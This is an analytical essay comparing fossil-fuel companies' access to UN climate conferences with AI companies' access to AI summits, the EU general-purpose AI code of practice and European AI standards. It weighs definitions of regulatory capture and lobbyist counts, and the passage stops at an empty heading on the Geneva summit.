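# Industry access to UN climate conferences and to AI governance forums: a comparison, and which safeguards would carry over

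## What is capture, and which forums are being compared?

Companies usually have some part in making the rules that would bind them. Fossil-fuel companies send people to the yearly UN climate conference, the COP (Conference of the Parties). AI companies take part in international AI summits, in the committee that writes Europe's technical standards for AI, and in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT. In both fields, critics accuse the industry of shaping the rules to suit itself.

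The evidence they bring differs, though. Climate campaigners count industry participants. A coalition called Kick Big Polluters Out searches the list of people registered for each COP for those with ties to oil, gas and coal. In AI governance, a count like that would miss much of what critics complain about, because a few companies can be invited to a meeting where others are absent. During the drafting of the EU code, the companies that build the models had their own workshops, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in current AI governance, notes criticism that the process favoured industry access over civil society participation. A count also doesn't show who spoke to the people writing the text, since many of those registered at a COP may never speak to a negotiator, while all twenty guests at a small meeting may have spoken to the drafters.

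### What counts as capture

The charge is usually called regulatory capture. Political scientists were writing about it in the 1950s, but the economist George Stigler made it famous. He argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation, which then works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never used the phrase.

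Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 literature review, as quoted in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), gives a broad and a narrow definition of capture. The broad definition covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. The narrow one covers only regulated monopolies that end up manipulating the agencies supposed to control them. Neither is much use for comparing these forums, because the broad definition would include a charity that persuades a ministry to adopt a stricter rule, and the narrow one requires a monopoly and an agency, which an AI summit does not have.

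Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for more. On their definition, capture happens when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should be able to show:

- an account of the public interest, definite enough that someone could prove it wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
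- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Carpenter and Moss require intent because an industry can benefit from a rule it never pushed for. Regulators drift and make mistakes, and a rule that serves the public may also suit firms. They accept that such a high bar may lead them to miss real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common at present. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission enforcing the act would come to share the railroads' views as it aged. The letter shows only that one interested lawyer expected this to happen, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that the railroads controlled the commission.

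This definition may be too strict. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the book, calls it exceptionally demanding and points to a footnote in which the editors concede that capture is hard to prove even in their best case, the old US airline regulator. Some influence also works without a plot. James Kwak, one of the book's contributors, describes "cultural capture", in which officials identify with the people they regulate, or defer to them, and sincerely come to share their outlook. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 studies, treats such social processes as a more common threat than bribery in established democracies. These processes would be hard to fit into a definition that requires intent.

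The public interest is also harder to identify for AI. The climate convention's stated objective is to keep greenhouse gases from building up to a dangerous level, and one can judge a COP decision against it. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has several aims. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) lists the protection of fundamental rights, safety and support for innovation. A company that asks drafters to drop a duty because it would slow innovation is appealing to one of the law's own aims. Whether dropping the duty would betray the public interest depends on how one weighs those aims, and people disagree about that in good faith.

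Capture also comes in degrees. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to the same book, distinguishes strong capture from weak. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the net benefit that a regulation must reach to be worth having. Suppose that the regulation would be worth having without capture, so that B − K ≥ η. Capture is strong if the loss it causes brings the net benefit below that threshold, so that B − K − C < η, and weak if the net benefit still reaches it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most agencies suffer at most from weak capture. Nobody has measured C for a COP decision or an AI standard, so we can't use the formula to classify capture in either case. But it does imply that proof that companies had weakened a code of practice would not be proof that the public would be better off without the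 code.

### Presence, access and influence

Most of the evidence about these forums falls well short of showing capture, so it helps to distinguish capture from presence, access and influence. Presence means being at the event, as an oil company's employee is when attending a COP with a badge. Access means being able to reach the people who draft or decide, as a model developer can when it sits in a workshop with the people writing the EU code. Influence means changing what those people decide. Dickinson gives an example from California, where legislators rushed through a privacy law in 2018 to head off a ballot initiative. They relied partly on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders, which he says softened the law's requirements.

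Even there he does not accuse anyone of bad faith, and he grants that the law gave users meaningful new rights. Influence can be entirely proper. If a company shows that a draft duty is technically impossible and the drafters fix it, the company has had influence and the public may well be better off. A company can also have influence without attending the conference, if it has already persuaded its own government.

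### The four forums

How a forum decides matters here because it determines whom a company would have to persuade.

The COP is the yearly meeting of the Parties to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), which are the countries that have joined it and the EU. Only the Parties make decisions, but accredited organisations may attend as observers. A COP mostly produces decisions, such as the call in Dubai in 2023 for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems. These carry political weight, but few of them create legal duties. Occasionally a COP adopts a treaty, as in Paris in 2015, and a treaty binds the states that ratify it. The Parties never agreed on a general voting rule, so they decide substantive matters by consensus, which means roughly that no Party formally objects. In Cancún in 2010 the president of the conference pushed the texts through over Bolivia's objection, but a determined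 government can usually hold up a decision, so a company that wants a passage blocked may need the support of only one government.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in 2023, followed by Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with Geneva next. They have no founding treaty or standing rules of procedure. The host government decides whom to invite and leads the work on a closing declaration, which is not legally binding and which other governments can choose whether to endorse. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris declaration in 2025. Companies sometimes sign separate documents. In Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments, much as about fifty oil and gas companies signed a decarbonisation charter at the Dubai COP.

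The code of practice dates from July 2025 and covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Gardhouse and colleagues describe it as voluntary guidance on how model providers, the companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, can comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties are legally binding, so a provider that does not sign the code has to show compliance in some other way. Independent experts wrote the text as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups, under the AI Office of the European Commission. They took comments on successive drafts from providers, civil society, academics and others, who had no vote. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, then assessed whether the code was adequate. Each provider chooses whether to sign, and a code without the largest ones would achieve little, which probably gives them some leverage over the drafters.

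JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for the AI Act. Because the European Commission requested them, they are called "harmonised standards". Following them is optional, but once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. That presumption is very valuable to companies. Experts sent by the national standards bodies draft each standard by consensus, and the national bodies then approve it in a weighted vote. The work has run late. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which these standards are meant to spell out, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse and colleagues note.

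| Forum | What it produces | How binding that is | Decision rule | Who formally decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COP | Decisions; occasionally a treaty | Decisions mostly political; treaties bind the states that ratify them | Consensus, for want of an agreed voting rule | The Parties (states and the EU) |
| AI summits | Declarations; in Seoul also company commitments | Not legally binding | No fixed rule; each government endorses or abstains | Governments; companies for their own commitments |
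| Code of practice | One code in three chapters | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding duties | No vote; the chairs settle the text after rounds of comment | The Commission and the AI Board assess it; each provider decides whether to sign |
| JTC 21 | Harmonised standards | Voluntary, with a presumption of compliance after publication in the Official Journal | Consensus among drafters, then a weighted vote | National standards bodies approve; the Commission decides on publication |

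Governments make the final decision on the official texts at the COP and the summits, so the surest way for a company to influence those texts is through a government. Much of the substance of the code and the standards takes shape earlier, while a fairly small group of experts is writing them, so access to that group matters more.

### Why consultation and capture can look alike

If a company asks for a duty to be removed and the next draft omits it, the company may have pressured the drafters, it may have had the better argument, or the drafters may have already decided to drop the duty. An outsider cannot tell which by comparing the two drafts. Wallach raises this problem with a chapter of the Carpenter and Moss book in which Susan Webb Yackee inferred capture at the US Department of Transportation from heavy business participation combined with consistent business influence. He objects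 that her data would look the same if businesses had won their arguments legitimately.

A full public record is of limited help. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to US federal agencies in 40 AI-related consultations. They looked for "information capture", where well-resourced firms gain control by supplying more technical material than anyone else, but found little support for the idea that comments alone produce it. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence, while those from universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law.

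That is reassuring about public comments, but we can infer little from it about closed meetings. Counting citations also misses what a company knows about its own systems but cannot cite a source for. Tran and colleagues refer to work by Love on 854 federal rules, which found that in roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court. So even when an agency says it considered a submission, that is weak evidence of influence.

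### Why rule-makers need to hear from companies

Rule-makers consult AI companies partly because they need knowledge that the companies have. Dickinson describes two gaps in what officials know. They may lack technical expertise, since agencies struggle to recruit and keep specialists. Even officials with this expertise will not know how firms use the technology in practice, such as how they adjust a system after release or which trade-offs they make. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists safety tasks for which he thinks only the developer of a leading model could take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security vulnerabilities and monitoring for illicit use. Rule-makers have good reason to consult developers when writing rules for those tasks.

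This dependence can tilt a rule towards industry even without capture. Moss and Carpenter cite a model by Nolan McCarty in which regulators who sincerely pursue the public interest still reach decisions that seem to favour firms, because only the firms have the specialised information. McCarty argues that in some cases this may be the best available result, better for the public than a ban or no regulation. Wallach doubts one of the model's key assumptions, that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. That doubt seems right to me for AI, since Ball himself writes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. A developer can explain how it tests a model, but it has no special knowledge of how the model will affect a school or a newspaper's income, so the drafters need to hear from other people about those effects.

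Companies also have reasons to slant what they tell officials. Dickinson, who is generally sceptical of new technology laws, warns that dominant firms present their own internal practices as "best practice", knowing that smaller rivals will struggle to match them. But he does not think rule-makers should shun industry input.

The climate talks have produced three safeguards, some already in use and others still only demanded. A disclosure rule requires participants to state who they work for, who pays them or who nominated them. A firewall keeps anyone with a conflict of interest out of some or all stages of rulemaking. Structured consultation sets out who the drafters hear from, when and in what form, and how the drafters must respond.

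## How do fossil-fuel companies get into UN climate conferences, and in what numbers?

An oil company can register staff for a COP only through someone with the right to nominate participants, usually a government, an accredited observer organisation or the host country. Nominees receive a badge for the Blue Zone, the restricted part of the venue where the negotiations take place. Some badges give more access than others, so it matters who nominates a company's staff.

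### Four ways in

A place in a country's official delegation gives the most access. Under the UNFCCC's *Parties and Observer States User Manual* (2023), a "Party delegate" attends the negotiations and can enter the areas connected with them. Heads and deputy heads of delegation can also enter some areas that are closed to other badge holders. Governments choose their own delegates, and some bring company staff. The UNFCCC secretariat, which runs the conference, has no control over whom they bring (Euronews, 2026). *Fossil fuel lobbyists flood COP30 climate talks in Brazil* (2025), a press release from the Kick Big Polluters Out (KBPO) coalition with its count for the Belém conference, lists 22 fossil-fuel delegates with France, 33 with Japan and 17 with Norway. The French group included Patrick Pouyanné, the chief executive of TotalEnergies, and the Norwegian group included six senior executives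 of the national oil company, Equinor. These people belong to the same team as the negotiators but do not necessarily negotiate, since each government decides who speaks for it.

Governments can also register people outside the official delegation, on a Party overflow badge. The UNFCCC manual describes the holders as people who don't attend the negotiations, such as bodyguards, press staff, drivers and interpreters, but governments use the badge much more widely. The UNFCCC's *Provisional list of registered participants* (2025) for COP30 has 11,990 people on overflow badges, slightly more than the 11,519 in official delegations. Australia lets anyone apply. The Australian Government's *Party Overflow Badge FAQ* allows holders to observe most negotiations, but not to enter closed sessions or speak for the country. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *COP party overflow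 FAQs* mention access only to "some negotiations", as space allows.

KBPO makes the bigger claim that overflow badges let lobbyists see the inner workings of the negotiations. The Australian terms don't support this if it means access to closed meetings, but they do give the holder two weeks in the same halls as the negotiators, with a badge that carries the country's name. NGOs want overflow badges too. Climate Home News' *Bigger share of COP29 badges for Global South NGOs upsets rich-country groups* reports that when the secretariat cut the number of badges for observer groups from rich countries before COP29, the coordinator of the research organisations warned that more NGOs would ask governments for overflow badges.

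Companies can also come with an observer organisation. UN agencies, intergovernmental bodies and NGOs can be accredited as observers, and "NGO" includes business associations. Each accredited organisation gets a limited number of badges but can give them to anyone, including staff of a company that isn't accredited. The UNFCCC's *Observer Handbook for COP 30* (2025) invites observers to attend open negotiations, including contact groups (working meetings on a particular text), and to take part in side events. Observer organisations have long been the industry's main route into the conferences. From 2003 up to COP28, people from trade associations representing big polluters attended at least 6,581 times and declared employees of fossil-fuel companies at least 945 times, according to KBPO figures published by Global Witness, a campaign group in the coalition.

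The host country can also invite guests. The UNFCCC's *Notification to Parties and Observer States* (2026) lists "Host Country Guest" as a separate badge category, without specifying what access it gives. The host is well placed to help its own companies. At COP28 in Dubai, the United Arab Emirates nominated 7.6% of the people on KBPO's list, more than anyone else, and most of these nominees came from state-owned businesses.

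That last figure comes from *Tracing inclusivity at UNFCCC conferences through side events and interest group dynamics* (Xie, Escher and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of who nominated 2,347 of the people KBPO identified at COP28. National oil companies came mostly through governments, usually those of developing countries. International oil companies relied more on business associations based in rich countries. The United States government didn't appear in the network of nominators, although several American business associations did. Counting only government badges would therefore miss much of the Western oil companies' presence, while counting only trade associations would miss most of the state-owned companies.

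Kick Big Polluters Out (KBPO) counted 1,602 fossil-fuel lobbyists at COP30. Of these, 599 had overflow badges and 164 had official government badges. The other 839, just over half, came by other routes.

### The numbers

Kick Big Polluters Out (KBPO) began its yearly counts with COP26 in Glasgow. The figures for the first four conferences come from two Global Witness publications, *Record number of fossil fuel lobbyists granted access to COP28 climate talks* and *Fossil fuel lobbyists eclipse delegations from most climate-vulnerable nations at COP29*. The second also gives the totals for Dubai (COP28) and Baku (COP29).

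| Conference | People KBPO classed as fossil-fuel lobbyists | Registered participants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| COP26, Glasgow, 2021 | 503 | not calculated | not calculated |
| COP27, Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | 636 | not calculated | not calculated |
| COP28, Dubai, 2023 | 2,456 | 97,372 | 2.5% (1 in 40) |
| COP29, Baku, 2024 | 1,773 | 52,305 | 3.4% (1 in 30) |
| COP30, Belém, 2025 | 1,602 | 42,170 | 3.8% (1 in 26) |

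The number of fossil-fuel lobbyists almost quadrupled between COP27 and COP28, but some of that increase probably comes from better data. COP28 was the first conference to require participants to state whom they represented, and Global Witness says this revealed many lobbyists who would previously have gone unnoticed. Nobody knows how many lobbyists went unnoticed at COP26 and COP27, so it's safer to start any comparison at COP28.

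At each of the two conferences since Dubai, the number of fossil-fuel lobbyists fell but their share of attendance rose, because total attendance fell faster. KBPO's headline for COP30 was that share, nearly one participant in 25, the largest it had recorded. The figure excludes 13,948 technicians, volunteers, security guards and other support staff. Including them brings total attendance to 56,118 and the share down to about one in 35. Excluding them seems reasonable to me, since they don't take part in the talks, but people who quote "one in 25" should know that it leaves them out.

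### Who counts as a lobbyist

KBPO works from the list of registered participants that the UNFCCC publishes at the start of each conference. For each person it looks at two things: the delegation that the person is registered with, and the employer or other affiliation that the person declared. If either one is a fossil-fuel organisation, the person counts. Kick Big Polluters Out's *KBPO's fossil fuel lobbyist research* (2025), the coalition's account of its method, defines a fossil-fuel lobbyist as a delegate who

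- represents an organisation, or is a member of a delegation,
- that one can reasonably assume to have the aim of influencing policy or legislation
- in the interests of the fossil-fuel industry, or of a particular fossil-fuel company and its shareholders.

A company meets the test if it has significant business in finding, extracting, refining, trading or transporting fossil fuels, or in selling electricity made from them. A trade association meets it if fossil-fuel companies make up a significant part of its board or membership, if it publicly presents itself as representing the industry, or if it has recently lobbied for the industry. Researchers go through the list line by line, using a script to check for lobbyists identified in earlier years, and fact-checkers verify the results. For COP29 they also searched the web for each organisation and gave the results to a language model, which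 proposed a classification with reasons and references. Investigators then checked all of the model's output by hand.

The count doesn't involve observing anyone lobby. KBPO acknowledges that there is no way to follow what an individual does at a COP, and writes that people count as representing their delegation "whether intended or not". It defends the word "lobbyist" on the grounds that anyone who applies to attend is trying to influence climate policy, and that nobody has to accept a badge from a fossil-fuel organisation. The first argument would also make climate campaigners lobbyists. That is a reasonable use of the word, but many readers will picture someone paid to press an oil company's case, and the count covers a much wider group.

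KBPO's definition is wide, as the ten largest trade associations in its COP30 count show. They account for 483 of the 1,602 people, and most of them represent business in general, such as the International Chamber of Commerce with 148 and the Chamber of Commerce of the United States with 20. One of the ten is ABEEólica, Brazil's wind-energy association, with 60. KBPO's rules can include such a group if enough oil companies are members. Xie and colleagues found that at COP28 people from the major oil and gas companies made up less than 10% of two of these delegations, those of the International Chamber of Commerce and the International Emissions Trading Association. Their chart of fossil-fuel companies with more than ten people on the COP28 list also includes Thailand's energy ministry and the Kuwait Institute for Scientific Research.

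A single association can also change the trend. The International Chamber of Commerce accounted for 26 people in the COP28 count. It was not in the top ten at COP29, where the tenth-largest association had only ten people, and then accounted for 148 at COP30. It may have brought a far bigger delegation to COP30, or the researchers may have treated its delegation differently. Without those 148 people, the share at COP30 would have been 3.45%, compared with 3.39% at COP29, so this association accounts for most of the rise between the two conferences. Location also matters. Four of the top ten associations at COP30 were Brazilian, with 206 people between them, and none of the four was in the top ten at the two previous conferences.

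The count also misses people because KBPO can classify participants only by what they disclose, and Transparency International has found that many members of national delegations don't disclose their ties. It leaves out banks, law firms and consultancies with clients in many sectors, even if they lobby for an oil company during the conference. KBPO therefore calls its figures conservative. Xie and colleagues expect hidden ties to make the figure too low and the inclusion of companies that are moving to renewables, such as Denmark's Ørsted, to make it too high. They found that the routes of entry looked much the same for oil and gas companies alone, which suggests that the broad definition doesn't distort the overall picture of how the industry gets in. I would trust the count to show those routes and the large scale of the industry's attendance, but not to measure a change of a few tenths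 of a percentage point from one year to the next.

### Why COP31 does not continue the series

For COP31, in Antalya in November 2026, KBPO published a different kind of analysis. It listed 103 corporations and industry associations that had sent delegates and had a track record of being "notably misaligned with or obstructing climate policy" (Common Dreams, *'Kick These Big Polluters Out!' Worst-of-the-Worst Corporate Obstructionists Dominate UN Climate Summit*). KBPO chose them using ratings from InfluenceMap, a think tank that assesses corporate lobbying (UA.News, *At COP31, delegates from 103 industry groups outnumbered delegations from vulnerable countries*).

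Only 60 of the 103 were fossil-fuel groups. Down To Earth (2026) also lists 16 financiers of fossil fuels, six agriculture and food groups, three technology groups and 20 associations that span several sectors. These figures add up to 105, so the categories may overlap or one of the figures may be wrong. Amazon was listed with 12 people, one fewer than ExxonMobil.

Some of the coverage did not make this distinction. Head Topics' *Fossil Fuel Delegations Dominate Cop31 Antalya Climate Summit* (2026) described more than 100 groups with direct ties to fossil-fuel interests and called this possibly the largest such presence ever, but gave the correct figure of 60 further down. The list does not support the claim of a record, because KBPO had not compiled a list on these criteria for earlier conferences.

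Down To Earth reports how the people from these groups were registered:

- 222 on Party overflow badges
- 203 through NGOs
- 45 as guests of Türkiye, the host
- 31 in official negotiating delegations

That makes 501 people, or roughly one participant in 180 if total registration was about 92,000, as Head Topics reports. KBPO's figure for the year before was one in 25. The two figures count different people, so they don't show whether more or fewer fossil-fuel representatives went to Antalya than to Belém. The new list includes staff of Amazon and of banks such as BNP Paribas (22 people) and HSBC (19), whom the old method would normally have left out. It can also leave out staff of fossil-fuel companies that InfluenceMap has not rated, or has not rated badly enough, whom the old method would have counted. Applying the old definition to the COP31 participant list would allow a direct comparison.

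KBPO may have had good reasons for the change. A list based on companies' lobbying records addresses the complaint that the old count treated a wind-energy association like an oil company. It also includes banks, which can have as much at stake as their clients. However, the change ends the series at COP30.

### What the companies and the hosts say

Oil companies say they attend to contribute to the talks. At COP31 a representative of a major international oil company, speaking anonymously to Down To Earth, denied that the industry was interfering and said it took part to encourage engagement and help develop practical alternatives through an inclusive process. National Herald's *Fossil fuel advocates bagged over 5,000 UN climate summit entries* reports that the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, which had sent at least 28 people to recent conferences, said before COP30 that it would attend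 to "contribute to international debates on climate and energy".

Brazil's COP30 presidency appears to have welcomed business in general. In KBPO's press release, Pascoe Sabido of Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that investigates lobbying, rejected what he described as the presidency's claim that the conference was "the defining business opportunity of our time". That is an opponent's account, and it concerns business as a whole, so we can't tell from it how the presidency would answer the complaint about oil companies.

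Xie and colleagues provide a little evidence on what the industry's hosts do in public at a COP. In their network of organisations that ran side events on energy, 16% had nominated people on KBPO's list. These organisations mostly held events on renewable energy and seldom worked with other groups. This fits the companies' claim that they come to discuss alternatives and the campaigners' suspicion that they come to weaken the text equally well. A company that wanted to weaken a text would hardly do so at a public panel, and Xie and colleagues note that companies may also engage in activities at COPs that they rarely disclose.

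### What a head count can tell

All of Kick Big Polluters Out's (KBPO's) counts up to COP30 are of registrations. They are based on the UNFCCC's provisional list, which contains everyone who has registered, while the final list contains only those who received a badge. For COP30, the final *List of participants* (UNFCCC, 2025) has 31,832 people, excluding support staff, about a quarter fewer than the provisional list. If the people on KBPO's list dropped out at the same rate, about 1,200 of the 1,602 came. The phrase "granted access" in the press releases is accurate, but KBPO has also added up its first four counts and written that at least 5,368 lobbyists "attended". Someone who registered for all four conferences would be counted four times in that sum.

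KBPO often compares its totals with the delegations of poor or vulnerable countries. At COP31, it said, the people on its list outnumbered the delegation of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines by 100 to one, which implies that the country sent about five people. The comparison gives some sense of how hard it is for a small state to follow dozens of meetings at once. But it is a misleading measure of power, because of the two groups, only the delegation can block a consensus.

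The breakdown by badge is more useful than the total. The 164 people on government badges at COP30 were a tenth of KBPO's count, but they had the closest contact with decision-makers. The list also shows which governments brought them, so a journalist or member of parliament in Paris or Tokyo can ask the government why it did so. The other 1,438 formally had less access, and the list doesn't show how they used it.

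## On what terms do AI companies attend the AI summits?

An AI company usually attends an AI summit under its own name, at the invitation of the host government, whereas an oil company at a COP needs a badge from a government or an accredited organisation. The terms have varied between summits. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, point out that the series has no central secretariat, so each host starts more or less afresh.

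### Bletchley Park, 2023

The British government chose the guests for the first summit. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped to plan it, said there would be around 100, because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused meeting, unlike a COP. Many startups and investors wanted to come. According to *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, by the British technology news site UKTN, Clifford said the corporate places would go to companies "building the most powerful models". He denied that the government was shutting others out, and argued that companies whose systems might be dangerous should face proper scrutiny. Climate campaigners, by contrast, argue that oil companies should stay out of COPs because their products do the damage.

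The UK government's published list of attending organisations, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 120 entries: 46 from academia and civil society, 40 from industry, 27 governments and seven multilateral organisations. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* also counts 40 "industry and related organisations", 20 of them headquartered in the United States. It classes 34 of the 40 as technology companies, 18 of them large or established. The guests included many kinds of company besides the developers of the most powerful models, among them the German defence company Helsing, the cybersecurity firm Darktrace and Sony.

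The list doesn't name individuals or show how many staff a company sent, how senior they were or which sessions they joined, so it can't support a count like Kick Big Polluters Out's, which depends on each participant's declared affiliation. It is also hard to reconcile with Clifford's figure, since 120 organisations sending one person each would exceed 100. The categories are loose too. Cohere, a Canadian developer, appears under industry, while its research lab, Cohere for AI, appears under academia and civil society.

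Academia and civil society had the most entries on the British list, but not necessarily the best access. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that is critical of the industry and was itself on the list, writes that the summits have consistently reserved their second day for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few civil society representatives present. Hickok and colleagues also describe civil society participation at Bletchley as limited. The British list doesn't break attendance down by session, so these accounts can't be checked against it.

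Companies did not sign the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's main text. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, leaders of 28 countries and the EU signed the declaration, which calls on developers to submit their most advanced models for safety testing.

### Seoul, 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit over two days in May 2024. CSIS reports that they followed the Bletchley invitation list, though the event was smaller. On the first day, national leaders met online and a select group of companies presented the safety measures they had taken. Michigan Public (2024), a US broadcaster, reported, citing South Korea's presidential office, that the hosts had invited OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Samsung to this session. The other invitees were the leaders of the G7 countries, Australia and Singapore, and representatives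 of the UN and the EU. The hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting on the second day, so the five companies could speak to heads of government at a session without the Chinese government.

The official participants list, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), again gives organisations only.

| Entries on the official list | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 27 | 20 |
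| Industry and related bodies | 40 | 18 |
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 9 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 120 | 50 |

The Bletchley list leaves out the host government, while the Seoul list includes both host governments. Industry's share of the entries rose only slightly, from 33% to 36%, but the share of academia and civil society fell from 38% to 18%, half that of industry. One organisation, the Technology Innovation Institute, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, was listed under academia and civil society at Bletchley and among the companies in Seoul.

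Seoul also gave companies something to sign. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI governance documents, has 16 first signatories, among them OpenAI, Google, Samsung and China's Zhipu. They promised to:

- assess the risks of their most advanced models before releasing them and, as appropriate, before and during training
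- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they had adequately reduced it
- explain how they would keep risks within those thresholds and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't
- publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, in France

The companies kept a good deal of discretion. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate". A company can withhold sensitive commercial information if publishing it would cause harm disproportionate to the benefit to society. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks, so a company that involved nobody could comply by saying so. The commitments are voluntary, and the text provides for no penalty and no body to check compliance.

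The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, its statement at the end of the summit, presents them alongside the countries' agreements. AGORA, however, classifies the commitments as proposed by a private-sector company. Neither page shows who drafted them, which matters because a company that wrote its own commitments would have had far more influence than one that accepted a government's text.

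Companies didn't have to attend the summit to sign the safety commitments. Inflection AI and Zhipu were among the first 16 signatories but are not on the participants list. Tencent and SK Telecom are on the list but did not sign at the time. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. The Korea Times (2024) reported that 14 companies made the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a voluntary promise to promote diversity and inclusion so that everyone can benefit from AI, at a forum held alongside the summit. Eight of them had also signed the safety commitments.

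### Paris, 2025

France held the third summit in February 2025, with India as co-host. Hickok and colleagues describe a steering committee drawn from several sectors, working groups whose impact varied, and restricted access to the main summit. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts attendance at over 1,000 people, roughly ten times its figure for Bletchley. The two articles don't break attendance down by sector, so they don't show whether industry's share rose or fell.

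The safety frameworks promised in Seoul were due by the Paris summit, but the host had other priorities. According to the AI Now Institute, French organisers made public-interest AI a central theme, but the lasting news coverage was of President Macron promoting France's own AI companies. Alanoca and Okolo also see a shift from safety and governance towards innovation and national champions. A government that uses a summit to promote its own industry has a motive to give its companies a prominent place there. The United Arab Emirates may have had the same motive when it nominated staff of its state-owned businesses for COP28.

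### New Delhi, 2026

India's summit in February 2026 was on a different scale, though estimates of its size vary. Alanoca and Okolo cite 600,000 recorded participants, while Krishnan (2026), in *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*, wrote of "tens of thousands" of delegates from over a hundred countries. Some of the gap may come from counting visitors as well as delegates, since the summit admitted the general public and resembled a trade exhibition. Neither figure shows how many people could speak to a minister.

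Gupta (2026), in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, reports that government bodies organised approximately 40% of the 793 public events, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%, leaving about a quarter for everyone else. Gupta is the founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, and he published the analysis the day before the summit opened. His article doesn't explain how he classed events with several organisers, so the percentages are best read as estimates. They show who had a platform but don't measure influence over the declaration.

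Two meetings, the "CEO Roundtable" and the "Leaders' Plenary", gave company leaders a more exclusive platform. Gupta objects that there was no equivalent for trade unionists, human rights defenders or marginalised communities, and no "Civil Society Plenary" with comparable access to heads of state. He concludes that the format put multinationals on a par with governments and let AI companies negotiate possible rules directly with them. The claim about parity follows from the programme, but the claim about negotiation needs evidence of what people discussed in the meetings, which had not yet taken place when he wrote.

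The clearest case of unequal access came on the fourth day, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke. Hickok and colleagues report that heads of state and senior executives attended, but that the organisers did not admit civil society. Alanoca and Okolo relay the same complaint from Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office. Neither article gives the organisers' reasons. Security might explain a short guest list with so many heads of state present, but it wouldn't explain why the organisers admitted executives and not civil society.

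The organisers presented the summit as a way to democratise AI and give the Global South a voice, and it did differ from the earlier ones. It was the first that was not invitation-only. Beforehand, the Indian government set up working groups and expert engagement groups, and accredited events run by many kinds of organisation. Civil society sessions were part of the main programme. Hickok and colleagues, from the Global Network Initiative and the National Law University in Delhi, held their own event, which drew over 400 people. They accept that India created more room for civil society, and Nelson also welcomed the open admission. But they complain that the civil society discussions had little connection to the decisions.

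The New Delhi summit also produced two kinds of document (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Initially, 88 governments and international organisations adopted a non-binding declaration. Companies endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced. The companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, and to test those systems better in underrepresented languages and cultures. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued for regulation, called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, said that child safety, national security and loss of control over AI had been discussed informally but were missing from the official outcome.

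Companies brought investment as well as pledges. India's electronics minister said he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology within two years. Microsoft said it was on pace to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. A host that wants this money has a reason to treat chief executives as honoured guests, whatever they think about regulation. Some attendees told Nolan that the summit felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

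### The rules for Geneva

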